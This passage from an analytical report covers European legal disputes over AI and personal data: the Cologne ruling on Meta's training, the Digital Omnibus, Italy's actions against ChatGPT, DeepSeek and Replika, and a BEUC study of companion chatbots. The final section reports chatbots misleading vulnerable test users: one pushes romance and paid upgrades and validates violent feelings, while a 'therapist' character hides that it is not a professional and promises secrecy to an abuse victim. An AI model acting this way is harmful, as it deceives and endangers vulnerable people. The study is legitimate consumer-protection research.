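The two sides disagreed more sharply about necessity. noyb said Meta could ask for consent. It argued that if 10 per cent of users agreed, Meta's AI would have enough material to learn European languages, and that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had built better models without access to social media data. Meta replied that no less intrusive method would work as well for adapting its AI to each region. The German consumer group suggested synthetic or anonymised data, or using only people's interactions with the AI. The court found none of these alternatives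 reliable enough. It also thought scraping the open web would intrude more on people, since Meta's safeguards would not apply there.

noyb's point about competitors shows that a company can build a good chatbot without Facebook posts. It does not show that such a chatbot would know regional customs equally well, and noyb offered no evidence for the 10 per cent figure. But Meta had the burden of proof, and the court accepted its account of what it needed without a technical study to test it. A full trial with expert witnesses might have gone differently on this point.

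The dispute over opt-in and opt-out is part of the balancing test. A company that relies on consent can use data only from people who agree, while one that relies on legitimate interest can use it without asking, though Article 21 gives people a right to object. noyb argued that most people would never find the objection form, and that in 2024 Meta had required a login and a personal reason to object. The court examined the 2025 version and found it simple enough for an average user, who had about six weeks to object before training started. Users could also make their posts private.

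Users' expectations when they posted also matter. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2023 that Facebook users could not reasonably expect Meta to use their data for personalised advertising without consent, and the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Letter to Meta Ireland and Facebook Norway* (2025) applied the same reasoning to AI training. The Cologne court partly agreed, holding that users could expect AI training only from 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had first announced. But it allowed Meta to use older posts, mainly because they were already public and their authors could object.

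That reasoning does not cover people who appear in someone else's posts. A parent cannot use the form to withdraw a photograph of their child from a school's public page, and a person without an account cannot object to what a friend has written about them. The court acknowledged both gaps but considered the harm small, because Meta removes some identifying details and a single mention is unlikely to resurface from a very large dataset. Pesch replies that research on how much models memorise is too preliminary to support this conclusion.

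noyb's best argument concerns what happens after training. If a company cannot remove personal data from a model, a person who wins a case two years later gets very little. The court accepted that deletion was possible only to a limited extent. It took some comfort from Meta's promise at the hearing to leave such data out of future training runs, so that the information would gradually fade. The promise could help with later models, but copies of Llama that others have already downloaded stay as they are, as noyb had pointed out in its letter.

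### Sensitive data

The Cologne ruling is weakest on sensitive data, for which legitimate interest is not enough. Article 9 forbids companies to process data on health, religion, political opinions and the like unless an exception applies. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public about themselves, but not what they post about others, such as a comment about a cousin's illness. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice had ruled that the ban covers an entire dataset if the company collects it as a whole and cannot separate the sensitive items.

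The Cologne court still allowed the training. It drew on an earlier judgment that search engine operators need to consider the ban only once the person concerned has asked them to remove something. By analogy, Meta would have to act only on request. The court reasoned that reading the ban literally would make it impossible to train generative AI on large datasets in the EU, although lawmakers had said in the AI Act that they wanted Europe to lead in the technology.

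Pesch calls this the most irritating part of the judgment. The analogy is questionable, because a search engine can take down a link when someone asks, but Meta cannot easily remove a fact from a trained model. The practical concern behind it is real, since almost any large collection of text mentions someone's health or politics, but that is at least as much an argument for changing the law as for reading it narrowly. The judges left open whether a court in full proceedings would have to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

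### After the Cologne ruling

The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the dismissal convincing, but Pesch considered it a judicial failure. She also reports that the judges seemed to lean against Meta at the hearing on 22 May. They said that pooling Facebook and Instagram data would clearly breach the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data, and suggested that Meta wait two or three months. But in the judgment they decided that the act forbids only linking data about the same person. Her account of the hearing comes from two people who were present, one of them on the consumer group's side.

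The ruling also ended the one serious attempt to use the urgency procedure. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had planned to bar Meta from training on Germans' data for at least three months and given it until 26 May to respond, according to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025). According to Pesch, at the hearing the commissioner abandoned the view in his authority's 2024 paper that language models contain no personal data. On 27 May he dropped the plan, citing the judgment and the need for a consistent European approach.

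A Dutch foundation, SOMI, also tried to stop the training in another German court, the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein. On 12 August 2025 the court dismissed its application as inadmissible because SOMI had known of the plan since April but waited until late June to file. The court did not decide whether the training was lawful. The Cologne judgment is final on the injunction, but heise online's *Urgent decision* notes that the parties could still bring full proceedings.

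noyb does not appear to have followed its letter with a lawsuit. In noyb's *Annual Report 2025 out now!*, published in October 2026, it lists the letter among its main work on AI but mentions no case against Meta over training. The first collective action it has prepared is against CRIF, an Austrian credit agency. noyb says there that its work on new EU legislation has left it with fewer resources for other matters.

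### The Digital Omnibus

This legislation is the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital rules. Its amendments to the AI Act have been in force since July 2026, but the part on data protection is still a bill. The Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR, which would state expressly that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI.

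Supporters say the change would mainly bring certainty rather than a new policy. Companies already rely on legitimate interest for training, as Cornelißen (2026) observes in *Daten-Omnibus*, but their right to do so is disputed. The law firm Osborne Clarke welcomed the proposals, saying they clarified rules that had proved difficult to apply and were not a fundamental reversal. The Commission also proposed specifically permitting the use of sensitive data for AI, which would address the problem that the Cologne court had solved by analogy. The argument about certainty has some merit because the EDPB left each case to national authorities and the German courts had ruled only in urgent proceedings.

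In April 2026 member states explicitly opposed Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The EU's data protection authorities had supported the article in February on condition that lawmakers added safeguards, Agence Europe also reported. A compromise text of 21 May deleted the article, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency in July and restored the provision as Article 88bis.

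When the Irish draft leaked in September, noyb responded with *AI: EU Member States plan "digital expropriation" of Europeans*, objecting that companies could use decades of chats and posts, including data about people who had never been their customers, without asking anyone. noyb also disputed the economic case, arguing that large American companies would benefit most because most European firms have neither the data nor the capital to compete.

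The Council adopted its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). noyb had complained that Germany backed the AI provision, but Germany could have supported that provision and still opposed the whole text, and the German objections Rudl describes mostly concerned cookies. Critics did win one important point. The Council kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), although the Commission had wanted to narrow it.

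noyb says the approved text would make the use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. That is probably too strong. As Cornelißen and Rudl describe it, the provision still rests on Article 6(1)(f), which contains the balancing test, and people would keep a right to object. A company would no longer have to defend AI training as a legitimate purpose, but it could still lose on the balance.

noyb is more persuasive about the safeguards. The Commission's draft included an unconditional right to object, whereas the Council's text, by the account of noyb, merely refers to Articles 21 and 24, which apply anyway. Under Article 21 a company can refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds. If noyb's account is right, the Council has adopted the permission that the data protection authorities were willing to accept without adding much of the protection they asked for in return.

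The provision was still not law in December 2026. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate a final text with the Council. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political camps were still far apart in October. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them on privacy.

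## 2023 to 2026: how the groups judged Italy's actions, and what became of them

The Garante blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 after press reports of a data breach, not in response to a complaint from BEUC or noyb. Both groups later mentioned the block briefly, but neither asked other countries to copy it.

### What BEUC and noyb said

BEUC responded as soon as the Garante announced the order. Meyer (2023), in *Italy bans ChatGPT until OpenAI makes the hit A.I. respect Europe's privacy*, quotes an emailed statement in which Ursula Pachl spoke of the Italian authority "springing into action". She approved of the regulator moving quickly under existing law, and wanted an investigation at EU level and some activity from the product safety and consumer protection authorities. In April, BEUC sent letters asking the consumer authorities to investigate "as a matter of urgency", as RTÉ reported.

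noyb was less impressed. In April 2024, when it announced its complaint about the wrong birthday, noyb acknowledged that the Garante had addressed ChatGPT's inaccuracy. It did so under a heading that called the authorities' efforts so far "fruitless". The word covered the EDPB's taskforce as well as Italy, so it was not a verdict on the Garante alone.

noyb's description of the Italian case was premature. The Garante had formally charged OpenAI on 26 January 2024 and held the final hearing on 11 April, less than three weeks before noyb published its text. But noyb's criticism about accuracy had some basis. The Garante had told OpenAI in April 2023 to let people correct or erase false statements about themselves, and a year later OpenAI would neither correct nor erase the false date of birth for Schrems.

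### What OpenAI changed in 2023

OpenAI did make other changes. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) lists a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, all introduced within weeks of the order. According to Clyde & Co's *ChatGPT faces further investigation from the EU and Beyond* (2023), the new measures included confirmation of parental consent for users between 13 and 18. This check was weak because a child could falsely confirm consent, but OpenAI had no check at all before the order.

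The Garante clearly caused these changes, since it had made them conditions for lifting the block. The Cross-Border Data Forum article goes further and credits the European investigations with pushing OpenAI and other AI companies to establish a presence in Europe. It is doubtful that the Italian order had this effect on OpenAI, because the company founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the order. This also weakens noyb's suggestion that OpenAI went to Dublin because of the order, although registering a company is not the same as opening a working office.

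The order therefore did more to inform people and give them choices than to make ChatGPT's answers more accurate. That is a substantial result for a measure that lasted four weeks and involved no fine.

### DeepSeek refuses to answer

The Garante used the same power in January 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that had gained millions of downloads within days. This time Euroconsumers, a group of consumer organisations from several countries, had filed a complaint together with its Italian member, Altroconsumo. Altroconsumo also belongs to BEUC, but Euroconsumers is a separate organisation and the complaint was not a BEUC action.

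On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored the data in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The Garante found the reply wholly inadequate and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

DeepSeek's answer was legally weak, since the GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, even for free. It also left the Garante with nothing to negotiate. OpenAI had denied breaking the law but offered to cooperate, and was back in Italy within a month. The DeepSeek order was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, which describes the service as effectively excluded from the Italian market. The Garante's *Relazione sull'attività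 2025* (2026), summarised for the press in July, describes the order and does not mention lifting it.

The same summary records a third order of this kind, against the British Virgin Islands company that runs Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude images of real people. The Garante could act alone in these cases because the companies had no base in the EU. Once a company has an EU base, the one-stop-shop applies, which is how the Garante lost its case against OpenAI.

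### The €15 million fine

The Garante decided the ChatGPT case on 2 November 2024 and announced the result on 20 December. It fined OpenAI €15 million, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described as the first fine on generative AI under the GDPR. It also ordered the company to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online explaining how ChatGPT works and uses data.

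The decision listed five violations. OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the March 2023 breach. It had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training its models before training began. Its privacy policy was inadequate, and it had no system to check users' ages. It had also not properly carried out the information campaign that the Garante ordered in April 2023. OpenAI ran a campaign that year without first agreeing it with the Garante, which thought it too limited to reach the public.

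The Garante faulted OpenAI only for failing to choose and document a legal basis in time. It did not hold that legitimate interest could never justify training, which was the question noyb wanted answered in the Meta case.

The list does not include accuracy, although it was one of the Garante's four grounds in 2023 and central to both of noyb's complaints. The Garante had passed the matters it regarded as continuing to Ireland and kept those it regarded as finished. ChatGPT was still making false statements about people in November 2024, so the Garante probably passed the accuracy issue to Ireland.

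Notebookcheck's *OpenAI fined €15 million* (2024) reported that OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" and said it was nearly 20 times what the company had earned in Italy. The GDPR sets its maximum fines by worldwide turnover, so the comparison with Italian revenue is weak evidence that the fine was disproportionate. noyb does not appear to have published a comment on the fine.

### Why the Court of Rome annulled it

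OpenAI appealed to the Court of Rome. In March 2025 the court suspended payment on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the Garante's decision. The judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) deals with only one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case.

The Irish DPC formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its penalty proceedings 20 days earlier, and the judge accepted that it was entitled to do so because no lead authority existed at that point. But the Garante did not decide the case until November, more than eight months after the recognition.

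The GDPR does not state what happens to a case when a company acquires an EU establishment halfway through it, so the judge, Damiana Colla, relied on an opinion the EDPB adopted in 2019. Under that opinion, a company that sets up its main or only EU establishment during a proceeding benefits from the one-stop-shop from then on. Unless the first authority has already made its final decision, it must transfer the case to the new lead authority. Such opinions are not binding, but the judge treated this one as an authoritative guide. On this reading, the Garante should have sent the entire file to Dublin in February 2024.

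The Garante replied that the violations it had punished had ended before that date, so the rules in force at the time should apply. It relied on the EDPB's statement that the questions in its opinion arise "mainly" in cases of continuing violations. Colla answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". In her view, the EDPB had merely observed that a company is more likely to move during a long violation than a short one.

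She also argued from legal certainty. If the competent authority depended on whether a violation was finished, someone would have to examine the violation before knowing who was allowed to examine it. The violation over the missing age check, for example, might have ended when OpenAI introduced a check in April 2023 or continued because that check was too weak, and deciding which means judging the merits. Several authorities could also end up with parts of one case, as had happened here. Using the date of a final decision avoids both problems because nobody can dispute that date.

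This is a good argument for a fixed date, but not necessarily for that date. The day an authority opens its proceedings is just as easy to establish, and a company cannot change it later by founding a subsidiary. The EDPB had preferred the later date partly because the authority deciding a case is then more likely to be able to enforce the decision.

Colla also found that none of the exceptions applied. An authority can keep a case that concerns only people in its own country, take temporary measures under the urgency procedure, or act if the lead authority declines to. She noted that other national authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland after the recognition. She did not ask whether the people who made decisions about ChatGPT worked in Dublin or San Francisco, the point on which noyb had objected when its own complaints were sent to Ireland.

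The court annulled the Garante's penalty on this first ground alone, so it did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. It did not annul the orders of March and April 2023, which were not part of the appeal, and nothing in the judgment suggests that the original block was unlawful.

### Has anyone still got the power to decide?

Theodore Christakis and the Italian lawyer Giulio Monga published *Establish, Then Escape?* in June 2026, a week after the court released its reasons. They argue that the court took the case from Italy without showing that Ireland had the power to take it over. A lead authority gets its power from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT before it had an establishment in Ireland. They doubt that the DPC can punish OpenAI for its conduct at the launch, and fear that nobody else can either.

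The data breach of 20 March 2023 is the clearest example. A company has 72 hours to notify an authority of a breach, and PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) points out that this period ran out before OpenAI had registered its Irish company.

Christakis and Monga also consider how DeepSeek could use the court's reasoning. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the company separately because it has no EU establishment. If it gained recognition for an EU establishment a month before one of them was due to fine it, then under the court's reasoning the fine would be invalid and every other pending case would end.

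*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (ADVANT Nctm, 2026) takes a much calmer view of the outcome. It expects the DPC to take up the alleged violations and says the file "merely changes hands". The EDPB's opinion supports this view, since it would make little sense to transfer a case to an authority that could not act on it. But the opinion does not bind the courts, and a judge in Rome cannot give powers to a regulator in Dublin. If the DPC did fine OpenAI for conduct in March 2023, OpenAI would have an obvious ground of appeal. Christakis and Monga are right that the Court of Justice needs to settle the matter.

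Their warning that companies could exploit the ruling is plausible for the future, but it does not fit OpenAI's conduct well. The company founded its Irish subsidiary before any European authority had acted against it, and nothing in the judgment suggests that it timed the recognition to escape a fine.

In early June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, but no appeal seems to have been reported since. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, a representative of another country's authority announced shortly after the Italian fine that its own decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear imminently. But by March 2026 the annulled Italian decision was still the only final decision that any authority had published about the launch of ChatGPT.

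### noyb's criticism of the Irish regulator

The judgment leaves the case with Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which noyb has criticised for years. In September 2025 Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had worked for Meta for nearly eight years, as one of the DPC's three commissioners. noyb responded that a "US big tech lobbyist" was now policing the industry for Europe, PPC Land reports. noyb also claimed that the DPC had in effect not enforced the GDPR against large American companies, and that they had paid only 0.6 per cent of the billions it had fined them.

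The figure reflects the speed of the courts at least as much as the regulator's willingness to enforce. The DPC cannot collect a fine while the company's appeal is pending, and Meta, for example, is still contesting a fine of €1.2 billion. Courts also annul some fines on appeal. In the same month as the Rome judgment, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon, though it largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules. The Garante received nothing from OpenAI, so measured by money collected, it did worse than the DPC has done against the industry.

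The slow pace of DPC cases is better evidence for noyb. In January 2025 the EU's General Court was still ruling on how far the DPC had to investigate a complaint about Meta from 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. In a case about WhatsApp, the EDPB had to instruct the DPC to raise its proposed fine substantially. But in 2024 the DPC got Meta to pause its AI training and took X to court over Grok, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it does not enforce the law. It seems more willing to stop a company from doing something new than to punish it for something it has already done, and the OpenAI file concerns past conduct.

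### Replika and the companion chatbots

The Garante issued its first order against a chatbot in February 2023, before its order against ChatGPT. It restricted Replika, an app in which users talk to an animated companion. In May 2025 it announced a €5 million fine for Luka, the American company behind the app. The Rome judgment would threaten that fine only if Luka had gained an EU establishment before the Garante decided.

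Replika was also one of three products in a study that BEUC released in May 2026. DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at the Paris university Sciences Po, carried out the study in partnership with BEUC. The two groups invented three vulnerable users and had each talk to one chatbot. Mark, who wanted a girlfriend, used Replika. Maya, who needed advice about her mental health and a violent relationship, used a "therapist" character on Character.AI. Anna, a minor, used My AI, the chatbot built into Snapchat. The testers held unscripted conversations of about half an hour over six weeks in December and January.

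Replika became romantic even in its "friend" setting and proposed dates without prompting. It offered the paid version when conversations became emotionally or sexually intense. When Mark said that he sometimes wanted to beat women, it validated his feelings, but it provided helplines when he spoke of suicide. The Character.AI therapist was evasive about whether it was a real professional and assured Maya that it would keep her secrets. It did not direct her to the police or child protection services, even after she mentioned a child in a violent home. My AI refused sexual conversation and referred Anna to trusted adults and support services, but it sometimes broke off abruptly when she was in distress.

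The researchers' ranking of the three products is the least reliable part of their work. They tried each persona on only one chatbot, so My AI may have seemed the most careful partly because its tester was posing as a child. The individual failures do not depend on the ranking, since a chatbot that poses as a therapist and promises secrecy to a woman describing abuse is dangerous whatever its competitors do. The researchers also warn that results may change with a chatbot's version or language.

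The groups cite the Garante's fine as an example of enforcement against companion apps, and list its grounds as no legal basis, an insufficient privacy policy and poor age verification. They neither praise nor criticise the authority. They conclude from past enforcement that a privacy policy that looks lawful on paper may not reflect what a company does.

One of their results is relevant to the Garante's work, although they do not draw the connection. When a tester gave an age below the limit, Character.AI and My AI refused the registration but then accepted the same email address with a higher age. Replika permanently blocked the address. When users hinted that they were under 18, Replika asked them to confirm their age, while the other two ignored the hints. Replika was the only one of the three that the Garante had fined over age checks, though Luka may have had other reasons to tighten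 them. The system still relied on what users said about themselves, so a child who lied from the start could get in.
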